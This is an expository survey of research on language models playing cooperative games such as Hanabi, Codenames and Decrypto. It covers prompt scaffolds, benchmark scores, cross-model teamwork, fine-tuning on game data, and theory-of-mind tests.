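A language model reads and writes text, so it needs a program to connect it to the game. On each turn, the program describes what the player can see: the stacks, discards, tokens and lives, the teammates' hands, and what hints have revealed. It also gives a numbered list of legal moves. The model replies with some reasoning and the number of its chosen move, which the program carries out. If the reply breaks the required format or names an illegal move, the program has to ask again.

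The model has no information from earlier turns unless the program includes it in the new prompt. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, found that a player's full record of prompts and replies became too long for the models in games of more than 30 turns. Most models' games last more than 60 turns, so researchers have to choose what to include. The prompt, memory and other aids placed around a model are called its scaffold.

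The scaffold around a model can greatly affect its score. In *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4-turbo first wrote down what its partner's last actions meant, then chose a move, and finally checked that the move would not be a fatal mistake. With all three steps, two copies of the model averaged 13.33 points. Without the first step they averaged 10.33, and without the first and last they averaged 4.33 and lost all their lives in every game. Three weaker or cheaper models scored between 0.33 and 8.33. These averages seem to come from only three games each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

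### One hand in three scaffolds

Ramesh and colleagues made a much larger comparison, testing 17 models from eight developers in teams of two to five. Each model played the same ten deals at every team size, for a total of 40 games per scaffold. A separate copy of the model filled each seat. Teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had scored.

The three scaffolds, Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft, differ mainly in how they handle information from past hints. Suppose Ben holds four cards in a four-player game, and his teammates have given him one hint about red and one about 2s. The table shows what his prompt contains about each card in Watson and Sherlock. The left column gives the real cards, which he cannot see.

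| Ben's card | Watson: minimal information | Sherlock: deductions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow 2 | Rank 2 | Yellow, green, white or blue; 2 |
| Red 5 | Red | Red; 1, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Green 1 | Nothing | Yellow, green, white or blue; 1, 3, 4 or 5 |
| White 4 | Nothing | Yellow, green, white or blue; 1, 3, 4 or 5 |

Watson gives only the positive content of each hint. It includes the same information about what teammates know, because without it the models kept repeating hints.

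Sherlock adds the negative information as lists of what each card could still be, which the game software works out for every hand from the hints alone. If both green 4s are in the discard pile, the lists still include green 4 for Ben's last two cards, and he has to rule it out himself. Sherlock also includes a more detailed explanation of the rules, strategic advice, and an instruction to calculate probabilities before each move.

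In Mycroft, the model has to keep track of the right-hand column itself. Ben's prompt shows the direct hints about his own cards and the moves since his last turn, but nothing about what his teammates know. He also gets his previous prompt and reply, including his notes on every player's cards, which he must update each turn. If Ben plays his yellow 2, his other cards move up one place and he draws a new one. He must then note that the first card is red, that the next two are neither red nor 2s, and that the last could be anything. With five players, he has to do this for as many as 20 cards.

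### The scores

With minimal information, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points, while other models generally averaged less than 10. OpenAI's o3 did best with two, three and four players. With the supplied deductions, xAI's Grok-3-mini had the highest averages with three players (18.0) and four players (17.4). The strongest models scored roughly level with the bottom quarter of a large sample of human results.

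Models given identical prompts played in different styles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, sometimes too late to save the game. Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives, so its scores varied less.

Sherlock raised the scores of nearly all the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, but OpenAI's o4-mini gained only 0.6. Among the other models, only Mistral Medium 3 improved. The GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1.

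In one failure, a weaker model knew that it held the yellow 5 and that the yellow stack was at 2. It noted that the next yellow card had to be a 3, but played the 5 anyway, reasoning that a higher card might be safe in some situations. Ramesh and colleagues think the advice to save valuable cards such as 5s confused it. The weaker models handled simple instructions, such as always making the safe move, better than instructions that involved several aims and a probability calculation.

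The answer format may also explain the drop. With Watson, a model explains its reasoning before it rates the possible moves, but with Sherlock it has to rate every move first. Reasoning models have already thought about the position by then, while other models have to rate the moves before they have worked anything out. Ramesh and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 make mistakes this way, and expect that putting the reasoning first would probably bring its score back to the Watson level. The drop is therefore weak evidence that extra information about the cards makes these models play worse.

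Having a model choose the best of several answers it had generated helped only when the scaffold was poor. Choosing among five answers per turn raised Grok-3-mini's average score by about 1.5 points with the Watson scaffold but only 0.1 with Sherlock, where the model tended to give the same answer each time.

### Why removing deductions seemed to help

Ramesh and colleagues tried several prompts on Grok-3-mini before settling on Sherlock. One prompt, taken from an earlier benchmark, listed the possible colours and ranks of each card. The model averaged 14.5 points with this prompt and 15.4 when they deleted the lists, even though the lists contained only true and relevant information.

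Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the model was not using the lists effectively. Sherlock, which restores them and tells the model to calculate with them, averaged 16.1 in the same test. But Sherlock also adds the number of copies of each card and a warning about the final round, so the improvement may have other causes.

The difference of 0.9 points may also be luck. All these averages come from a single five-player deal, which the model played ten times with each prompt. In the same test, one game that ended at 3 points lowered Watson's average from 13.2 to 12.2, which is more than the difference in question. The result suggests the lists gave Grok-3-mini no large advantage on this deal, but it doesn't show that deleting them would help on other deals or with other models.

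### Keeping track of the game without help

Models scored lower in Mycroft, where they had to keep their own notes, than in Sherlock. Averaged over all team sizes, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini about 2.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini about 3.7 each. Mycroft still included the strategic advice and the request to calculate probabilities, so most of this loss probably comes from poorer information about the cards.

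The notes from one of o4-mini's games show how this happens. Its teammates had given it two hints about the same card, identifying it as a yellow 2. The model correctly noted that its other three cards were neither yellow nor 2s, and played the yellow 2. On its next turn, after a hint about red, it correctly marked two cards as red. But it again listed 2 as a possible rank for all three of its old cards, and yellow as a possible colour for one of them, even though its correct notes from five turns earlier were still in its prompt.

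Ramesh and colleagues measured such errors by having o4-mini compare players' notes from five deals with the correct deductions from the game software and rate them from 0 to 1. It rated Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 overall and its own 0.25. This fits the smaller drop in Grok-3-mini's score, but the ratings are rough. The software already provided the correct deductions, so counting the errors directly would have been more precise.

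### Can models tell what a partner means?

*LLM-Hanabi* tries to measure separately how well models understand why a teammate chose a particular hint, which even perfect notes about colours and ranks would not show. It tested 14 models, each playing 30 to 50 games in a team of five copies of itself.

Whenever a player gives a hint, it also writes down its reason and predicts how the receiver will interpret the hint. The receiver, who sees neither statement, writes down why it thinks the hint was given. After the game, another language model compares the statements and produces two scores, reported here out of 100:

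- the first-order score, for how well the receiver's interpretation matches the giver's reason;
- the second-order score, for how well the giver's prediction matches the receiver's interpretation.

Every model was better at interpreting hints than at predicting how a partner would interpret them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 for interpretation and 68 for prediction. Across the 14 models, average game scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the interpretation score and 0.58 with the prediction score. *LLM-Hanabi* concludes that developers should concentrate on teaching models to interpret their partners.

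The data don't fully support that conclusion. With only 14 models, a gap between correlations of 0.76 and 0.58 could easily be due to chance. Stronger models are also likely to be better at both explaining hints and choosing moves, so the correlation doesn't show that one skill causes the other. A model can apparently explain a hint well and still play badly. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B had nearly equal first-order scores, at about 82, but Llama averaged 1.8 points in the game and Qwen averaged 5.7, when converted to the usual 25-point scale.

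Models' explanations of their hints are also uncertain evidence. A model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with why it chose the hint, and copies of one model may describe a hint in similar terms because they are copies.

Every model had a low game score in *LLM-Hanabi*. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with the equivalent of 7.5 points out of 25, but it averaged more than 13 across team sizes with Watson. *LLM-Hanabi* dealt each player five cards instead of the usual four, though the prompt may explain more of the difference. It showed the last ten moves but did not list what teammates knew about their own cards. The same omission led to repeated hints in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues.

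Agashe and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test models' understanding of a game separately from their choice of moves. They wrote 66 scenarios from four cooperative games, 28 of them from Hanabi. For each scenario, they asked one question about the facts, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next move. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80 per cent of the factual questions correctly, but chose the best move less than 40 per cent of the time. Most of the models also did worse on questions about the partner than on factual ones.

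### Teams of different models

Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams of models, using the Mycroft scaffold. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points across the four team sizes, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok-3-mini player joined a team of o4-mini players, the average was about 1.7 points higher than for o4-mini alone.

Separately trained SAD agents, by contrast, score far lower with one another than with copies of themselves. SAD agents develop private codes by playing with their own copies, which the language models in these tests had no chance to do. The language models were also trained on large amounts of human writing, probably including advice about Hanabi, so they may interpret hints in similar ways from the start.

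The evidence for this advantage is still limited. It comes from one pair of models, and in the larger teams most players were copies of o4-mini. The two models' scores also had less room to fall, since their self-play scores were much lower than SAD's.

Agashe and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo and SAD more directly by pairing each with off-belief agents, which mostly use hints to share facts. The table shows average scores over three games.

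| Player | With itself | With off-belief level 1 | With off-belief level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |
| SAD | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |

GPT-4-turbo scored about as well with the new partners as with itself, while SAD's score fell by more than half. Three games are too few for precise averages, and off-belief agents are unusually easy partners for a player who reads hints literally. DeepSeek-R1 scored poorly with the human proxies in two-player games, although lost games counted as zero in that test.

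Shared knowledge of human conventions can cause mistakes. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 with three colours, three ranks and one life. GPT 5.2 held a yellow 1 that an earlier hint had marked as a 1, but the card was useless because the yellow stack already had one. It had also just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint about 1s again, expecting GPT 5.2 to notice that the new card was now marked too.

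Many human players follow a convention called Good Touch, under which players point out only cards that the team will eventually play. GPT 5.2 treated Gemini 3 Pro's hint as following this convention, and so treated both 1s as playable. It played the yellow 1, which had the older hint, and the team lost its only life. Both players interpreted the hint sensibly, but they had not agreed on which interpretation to use. This is a single example, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

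Fukushima and colleagues tested three models from 2026, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-A3B, by pairing them with Full, the hand-written program that chooses hints to prompt particular actions. The average score was 8.8 and the highest was 19. They warn against comparing these scores with those from full games, because two rules differed from standard Hanabi and some games stopped early. We therefore can't tell from this test whether newer models have improved on the 15 to 18 points of their predecessors.

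### Training a small model on Hanabi

Most of these experiments change only the prompt, but Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion adjustable weights. Before training, it sometimes got the basic situation wrong. At the start of one game, its teammate held two playable 1s. The model's reasoning mistakenly dismissed a hint about them as redundant because the teammate could already see its own hand, and the model pointed out the 3s instead.

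The first method trained the model to imitate the replies of o3 and Grok-3-mini in recorded games with Sherlock. Its average score rose by about 21 per cent, or roughly one point. It began to point out 1s early and play them, but it became overconfident and sometimes lost all its lives early in games with four or five players.

The second method was reinforcement learning, starting again from the original model. It used about 6,000 positions from o3's games, with a rating between −1 and 1 for each legal move. The model wrote 16 replies for each position, and training made it more likely to choose moves with higher ratings. The reward therefore depended on o3's ratings, not on the team's final score.

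This worked much better, raising the average score from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft. The Sherlock score was 4.2 points higher than GPT-4.1's with the same scaffold and about three points below o4-mini's. The comparison with GPT-4.1 somewhat overstates the trained model's advantage, since GPT-4.1 does better with Watson. Ramesh and colleagues tested the trained model on five deals per team size that it had not seen in training.

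The small language model's training data came from only 160 games. Ramesh and colleagues trained a conventional learning program from scratch on 64,000 games for each team size, and its average score never exceeded 8.8 over any stretch of 6,400 games. Such programs normally need tens of millions of games. The language model had an advantage because it could already read the rules and was trained on a much stronger player's ratings.

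### Did the training help with anything else?

Ramesh and colleagues then tested the model on other tasks, including a group guessing game. Ten copies of the model each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know how many players there are or what the others proposed. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot the target, so each player has to allow for what the others might do.

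The model trained on Hanabi won 73 per cent of 200 games, compared with 61 per cent for the original model. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated the test, the models won 71.5 and 60.5 per cent, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the other tests. EventQA consists of questions about the order of events in long texts. Text lengths are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

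| Test | Original model | After Hanabi training |
|---|---|---|
| EventQA, 64,000 tokens | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| IFBench | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 50.0 |

The gains on EventQA grow with the length of the text, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to practice in keeping notes over many turns. The change on IFBench is smaller than the reported margin of error, and the mathematics results mainly show that the model did not get worse at other tasks.

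It is harder to tell whether the model learned something specific to cooperation. During training with Mycroft, it also began to write longer replies and reason more before moving, which could help in a guessing game or any other task with many steps. One way to check would be to train a model in the same way on a game without teammates. If it improved just as much at group guessing, the gain would probably come from better general reasoning.

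## What do word-clue games show about predicting a partner's interpretation?

Clues in Codenames and Decrypto have no fixed meaning, so the clue-giver has to predict what their partner will associate with each one. Programs that share the same numerical record of word associations can predict each other perfectly, but they often fail with a partner that uses a different record. Language models adapt better to new partners. But in a small Decrypto experiment, models from 2024 and early 2025 were worse than people at understanding human hints. Most models asked to predict an eavesdropper's guess also seemed to ignore that the eavesdropper couldn't see the secret words.

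### The rules of the two games

Codenames has a board of 25 words. Nine belong to the team that starts, eight to the other team and seven to neither, and the last one is the assassin. Only the two codemasters, who give the clues, know which word is which. A clue is one word and the number of board words it relates to. The guesser must pick at least one word and may pick up to one more than that number. Picking a wrong word ends the turn, and picking the assassin loses the game at once. The first team to have all its words uncovered wins.

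Stephenson and colleagues describe a game in which a language model gave the clue "Hogwarts, 3" and its partner correctly picked SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. A clue for three words helps a team win faster than a clue for one, but it is easier to misunderstand.

In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. On each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit, in order. Bob and the eavesdropper, Eve, guess the code separately, and then everyone learns the code and both guesses. Eve never sees the keywords, but she sees which hints belonged to which digit on earlier turns. If "lightning" and "Zeus" both stood for 3, she will expect the next hint about storms to mean 3. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. If neither happens within eight turns, Alice and Bob win.

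Hints must refer to a keyword's meaning, not to its spelling or sound. Lupu and colleagues give the example hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC" for the code 4-1-3. A plane has two dimensions, programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on the website GitHub, and AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck". The hint "clone" works well for programmers but poorly for most other people.

### The Rational Speech Act model

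Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act model in 2012 to describe this kind of reasoning. The model consists of a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a listener who reasons about that speaker. Here u is a clue, m is a meaning the speaker might intend, and P(m) is the probability of that meaning before anyone speaks. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

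- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if the clue fits the meaning, and 0 if it does not.
- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(λ · [ln L₀(m | u) − C(u)]), where C(u) is the cost of using the clue.
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) · S₁(u | m).

The number λ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best clue. At 0 she ignores how well a clue works, and when λ is large she almost always picks the best one. Models of this kind allow for imperfect speakers because, as *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes, people's limited reasoning makes their choices only approximately optimal.

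Suppose a guesser has to identify the target among three equally likely words, WHALE, SHIP and BEACH, and the codemaster can say only "sea" or "animal". "Sea" fits all three words, and "animal" fits only WHALE. Neither clue carries a penalty, and λ is 1.

A literal listener who hears "sea" gives WHALE, SHIP and BEACH a probability of 1/3 each. One who hears "animal" is certain of WHALE. A codemaster who means WHALE chooses between the clues in proportion to the probabilities they give it, 1/3 and 1, so she says "sea" with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. If she means SHIP or BEACH, she has to say "sea". The pragmatic listener who hears "sea" therefore weights WHALE, SHIP and BEACH 1/4, 1 and 1, and divides by their sum, 9/4, to get probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

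| Word | Literal listener, after "sea" | Chance that the codemaster says "sea" for this word | Pragmatic listener, after "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHALE | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| SHIP | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| BEACH | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |

The pragmatic listener infers that a codemaster who meant WHALE would probably have said "animal". With λ = 2, the codemaster would say "sea" for WHALE only one time in ten, and the listener's probability for WHALE would fall to 1/21, or about 5 per cent. In the earlier Hanabi example, Ben assumed that Ann was nine times as likely to give her hint for a playable card. The Rational Speech Act model instead derives such ratios from what the speaker expects a listener to understand.

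Decrypto also has an eavesdropper. Lupu and colleagues replace the bracket in the speaker's formula with

β · ln L₀(m | u) + ε · ln(1 − P_Eve(m | u)),

where P_Eve is the probability that Eve guesses the code, and β and ε, between 0 and 1, express how much a misunderstanding or an intercept would matter on that turn. Bob's belief then becomes

P_Bob(m | u) ∝ L₀(m | u)^(λβ) · (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^(λε).

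Suppose Alice's hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" could mean star, because stars run on nuclear fusion, or jazz, because jazz fusion is a style of music. If Bob takes the hints literally, the codes 1-3-4 (star) and 2-3-4 (jazz) are equally likely. But if Alice hinted at jazz with "saxophone" on an earlier turn, Eve may put 80 per cent on 2-3-4 and only 10 per cent on 1-3-4. With λ, β and ε all equal to 1, Bob gives 1-3-4 a weight of 0.9 and 2-3-4 a weight of 0.2, which makes star about 82 per cent likely. Alice would have avoided such an obvious musical hint if she had meant jazz, but Bob has to consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs to see this. If it is the eighth turn and Eve has no intercepts yet, one intercept can't make Alice lose, so ε is 0 and Bob again treats the two codes as equally likely.

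These formulas assume that both players agree on which clues fit which words. In an extended version of the model, Bob considers several kinds of speaker with different habits and averages over them. He will often misread Alice if he thought her actual habits were unlikely.

### Programs with the same associations

Early Codenames programs avoided most of this reasoning. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, often 300, learned from a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so a program can measure how closely two words are related by the angle between their lists. Word2Vec and GloVe are two well-known embeddings, built by different methods.

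The codemaster looks for a clue that is closer to several of its own team's words than to any other word on the board. The guesser picks the words closest to the clue. If both use the same embedding, the codemaster predicts the guesser's picks perfectly, but only because both rank the words in the same order.

Word embeddings differ in how they rank nouns by similarity. Lupu and colleagues found this in Decrypto with programs that draw each hint from the K nouns most similar to the keyword. "Oil" is the 50th most similar noun to "fire" in GloVe but is not among the top thousand in Word2Vec. A GloVe player with K = 50 may therefore give "oil" as a hint for "fire", which a GloVe partner reads correctly but a Word2Vec partner has little reason to connect with the word. A larger K helps identical partners because it makes hints harder to intercept. But once K exceeds 128, most games that pair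 the two embeddings end because the partner has guessed wrong twice. Self-play rewards obscure hints in Decrypto much as it rewards arbitrary colour codes in Hanabi.

People have trouble with such clues too. In one game reported by Stephenson and colleagues, Word2Vec gave the clue "Deer, 3" for BUCK, BEAR and ROBIN. A buck is a deer, but the program included the other two only because they were statistically closer to "deer" than the remaining words. A person would expect the clue to name something the words have in common, such as "animal".

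### Learning which associations a partner uses

A program that doesn't know which associations its partner makes can try several sets of associations and keep the one that works. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (Archibald and Brosnahan, 2024) presents the first Codenames agent of this kind, the Adaptive Codenames Ensemble (ACE). ACE contains up to seven ready-made players, called experts, each with a different embedding. On every turn it chooses one expert to give the clue or make the guesses, then observes the result.

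ACE has to balance using the best expert so far against testing the others. It picks the expert i with the highest value of

r̄ᵢ + c · √(log N / nᵢ),

where r̄ᵢ is the expert's average rating with this partner, nᵢ is the number of turns it has played, N is the total number of turns, and c is 0.5. Suppose there are two experts and 20 turns have passed. An expert with an average of 1.0 over 19 turns gets about 1.20. One with an average of 0.4 from a single turn gets about 1.27, so ACE tries it again.

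Archibald and Brosnahan also had to invent the rating, because a win or loss gives little information about individual turns. They listed the 36 possible results of a turn and used simulated games to learn a value for each. For example, finding two of the team's words without a mistake has a value of 1.94, and picking the assassin straight away has a value of −9.74. A team's rating is the average value of its turns. If two teams have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that team A beats team B is 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

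In tests, ACE played runs of 50 consecutive games with the same partner. With a Word2Vec codemaster, the ideal guesser was the Word2Vec expert, rated 2.08. ACE was rated 2.04, although it started with no information about which expert to use. The single guesser that did best across all partners, a combination of Word2Vec and GloVe, was rated 0.23 with this codemaster. By the formula, a team with ACE would beat a team with that guesser about 86 per cent of the time.

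ACE did worse when its experts did not include the partner's own embedding, as would usually be the case with a stranger. With the same Word2Vec codemaster, its rating fell to 0.20, slightly below the best all-round guesser's 0.23. Across all partners, ACE was also slightly worse than that guesser, but as a codemaster it rated 0.86, against 0.63 for the best single expert. This comparison favoured the single experts, because Archibald and Brosnahan chose them based on their results with the same partners used in the test.

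So ACE can quickly recognise a familiar set of associations, but it can't learn a new one. Its partners were all programs with fixed associations, whereas people adjust their wording when they repeatedly name things for each other.

### Language models as codemasters and guessers

Language models know far more words and references, such as "Hogwarts", than the embedding programs do. Stephenson and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 boards, mostly in a one-team version of Codenames. The score is the number of turns the team needs to find its nine words, so lower is better. A game that ends with the assassin counts as 25. They played four of the models in every combination of codemaster and guesser, but paired each of the other five only with itself because of cost or usage limits. They could not reliably pair language models with embedding programs because the programs lacked many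 of the words the models used as clues.

The table compares the embeddings with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, the four models that had varied partners. The figures for language models are averages over four pairings of a model with itself and twelve with another model.

| Codemaster | Guesser | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | GloVe | 5.2 | 0% |
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 6.8 | 0% |
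| GloVe | Word2Vec | 12.2 | 24% |
| Word2Vec | GloVe | 12.4 | 22% |
| Language model | Same model | 10.5 | 15% |
| Language model | Another model | 10.9 | 17% |

Changing the partner hardly affected the language models' scores but more than doubled GloVe's, and a higher score is worse. As in Hanabi, the language models probably benefit from all being trained on human writing, since they have similar associations with words like "picnic" or "wizard". However, their advantage over GloVe with a different partner is modest, and even when paired with copies of themselves they needed far more turns than two GloVe players.

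Results also depended on the role. The next table averages each model's results over its four possible partners.

| Model | Average number in its clues | Games lost as codemaster | Games lost as guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.3 | 11% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 15% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.6 | 17% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 23% | 17% |

The more words a codemaster tried to cover with one clue, the more often its team hit the assassin. Claude's teams took fewer turns to win, about 7.3 on average against 8.7 for Llama's, but the penalty of 25 for each loss gave Claude the worst average score. Gemini was the safest guesser, partly because it sometimes stopped before reaching the codemaster's number.

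Caution is less useful in the full two-team game because a slow team can lose to a faster one. With the same model in both roles, Claude had the highest win rate of the four models when it moved first (57 per cent), and GPT-4o had the highest when it moved second (59 per cent). A model's ranking therefore depends on how much the rules reward or penalise risk, as well as on how well it predicts its partner.

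OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the language models in the one-team game, with an average of 8.4 and 13 per cent of games lost. It played only with copies of itself, so its result doesn't show how well it would play with other partners.

Individual mistakes show more directly where predictions failed. Codemasters often chose a clue for its strong link to one word and neglected the others. GPT-4o gave "Picnic, 2" when its remaining words were PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH. The guesser picked PLATE and then JAM, which belonged to someone else. Llama gave "Spark, 2" when the assassin was BOLT. These models could see the whole board but did not check which other words the clue would bring to mind for a guesser.

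Guessers could also misjudge the codemaster. After the clue "Wizard, 1", a model correctly picked STAFF, then picked HOOD, an opponent's word. A wizard may wear a hood, but a codemaster who wanted both words would have said 2. o1-preview and o1-mini made an extra guess like this on about 15 per cent of their turns, whereas people rarely make one without a particular reason.

None of these games included people. Stephenson and colleagues describe earlier work in which participants preferred an agent built on GPT-2, an early language model, to the other agents they played with. Archibald and Brosnahan mention another project, in which a new way of scoring candidate clues helped people identify a program's target words. Both projects predate the models in the tables.

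### Codenames in the MINDGAMES competition

Many more agents played Codenames in a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses the results of 944 agents from 76 teams in four games with no human players. One of the games was Codenames, played by two pairs of agents. Some entrants trained small models on recorded games, while others gave larger models elaborate prompts or let them write code.

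In the final stage, 339 of the 879 Codenames games (38.6 per cent) ended because a codemaster gave an illegal clue, usually one that directly gave away a word on the board. In the qualifying stage, errors had ended 85.4 per cent of games. A single illegal clue lost the game in the competition, whereas Stephenson and colleagues had let a model try again up to ten times, so illegal clues barely affected the scores in their study.

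Games that end in errors make the rankings hard to interpret. The agent from the team RLGaming had the highest Codenames rating of the three leading small-model entries. Of its 69 games, 36 ended with an opponent's error and six with its own. Only 27 ran to a normal finish, so much of its rating may reflect opponents who broke the rules. STARS, another of the three, ended 17 of its 69 games with its own illegal clues, even though it used code to filter candidate clues.

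The team In2AI built the best overall agent across Codenames and two other games by training a small model, Qwen3-8B. It finished ahead of agents that used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 with prompts alone. In2AI rewarded the model for decisions that affected the outcome and taught it to follow the rules. It caused an illegal ending in only four of its 69 Codenames games. The result shows that training on these games can outweigh model size, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better predictions of a partner.

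Codemasters and guessers won about equally often, which is unsurprising because teammates win or lose together.

### Understanding people's hints in Decrypto

Lupu and colleagues first had programs play Decrypto with each other: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the embedding programs. With K set to 16, which kept hints fairly obvious, the two embedding programs had few misunderstandings with each other and lasted longer than every team of language models, but they did badly when paired with language models. Among the language models, teams of different models did no worse than teams of the same model, and misunderstandings depended mainly on which model played Bob.

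The models were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them, and Eve won most games. Poor prompts don't seem to explain this. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of instructions on the two Llama models, and model size remained the best predictor of game length. The prompt mattered less than in Hanabi, probably because Decrypto players don't have to keep track of cards.

They then recorded ten full games in which two novices played as Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. To test a model as Bob, they replayed these games with the same human hints and Eve's original guesses, replacing only Bob's guesses. Each language model played the ten games three times, and the table shows averages per set of ten games. Bob can make at most 20 wrong guesses in a set, because a game ends after his second wrong guess.

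| Bob | Games won | Bob's wrong guesses | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, in the original games | 40% | 11 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 16.7% | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 17.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.3% | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion version | 0% | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| GloVe | 0% | 20 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 20 | 3.0 |

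The people won four of their ten games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. Repeating the replays adds little information, because they use the same ten sets of hints. Claude made more wrong guesses than the people did, but the difference was less than two per set, so the experiment can't establish that it was worse. The gap is more convincing for the other models. GloVe and the small Llama model guessed wrong twice in every game, usually within about three turns, on hints that human partners had mostly understood.

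Replaying games gives every model identical hints, but those hints were meant for a different partner. In the original games, Alice saw each of Bob's guesses and could give plainer hints after a mistake or build on an association that had worked. In a replay she can't respond, so a model that misunderstands one hint gets no extra help with the next. Pairs who lost through two wrong guesses also stopped playing, so a model that would have guessed better has no later hints to use. Both limitations favour the human partner. The design also doesn't test how well people would understand hints from a model.

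Neither success with other models nor training on written theory-of-mind problems carried over to human partners. The 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model was the strongest language model when the models played only with each other, but with human hints it did worse than GPT-4o and the larger Llama. A version of the small Llama that other researchers had trained on stories about people's beliefs did slightly worse than the original.

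Models played better against people than with them. When Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1 replaced Eve in the recorded games, the human pairs would have won only 20 per cent of them. The pairs would also have won 20 per cent against a GloVe program, although it made nine intercepts per set, compared with 14 or 15 for the two language models. Eve can often succeed by grouping similar hints under the same digit, while Bob has to find the link Alice had in mind.

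### Three tests of theory of mind

Scores in the game depend on vocabulary, strategy and theory of mind. Lupu and colleagues tried to isolate theory of mind by asking questions during play that were based on experiments with children.

In one such experiment, a child opens a box of Smarties and finds pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child had expected to find and what another child would expect. For the Decrypto version, the researchers put three separate questions to the model playing Eve:

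- What are the four keywords?
- The keywords are now revealed. What did you think they were before?
- The keywords are now revealed. What would a second eavesdropper, who hasn't seen them, think they are?

The second question tests representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own belief has changed. The third tests false belief, the ability to recognise that somebody else is mistaken. Lupu and colleagues used only turns on which Eve's first answer was wrong. A model passed the weak version if it didn't give the real keywords when asked what it had believed earlier or what somebody else would believe. To pass the strong version, it had to repeat its first answer exactly.

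Most models did well on the weak version, and Llama 3.1-70B did slightly better than newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. No model passed the strong version more than 10 per cent of the time. This is hard to interpret as a failure of theory of mind, because a model that answers each question separately doesn't remember its earlier guess, and a second eavesdropper could reasonably guess four different words from the same hints.

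The remaining test is of perspective taking. After giving her hints, Alice has to predict which code Eve will guess. Eve guessed the right code on about 52 per cent of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn. Reminding the models in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

Lupu and colleagues think the models failed in two ways: they answered from their own knowledge instead of Eve's, and they gave hints from which they themselves predicted Eve would guess the code. The results alone don't prove either. If Eve is right about half the time and her mistakes are spread over many codes, the correct code is the best single prediction on most turns. A model that always named it would be right 52 per cent of the time, and Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. Asking the models how likely Eve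 was to succeed would have shown whether they were making a sensible best guess or believed she could not fail.

The models' written explanations are better evidence. On the first turn, Eve has no earlier hints, so she can only guess at random among 24 codes. Llama's explanation included this point, but the others described how she would work out the answer, as if she could see the keywords. If Alice attributes the same knowledge to Bob and Eve, she can't choose a hint that only Bob will understand.

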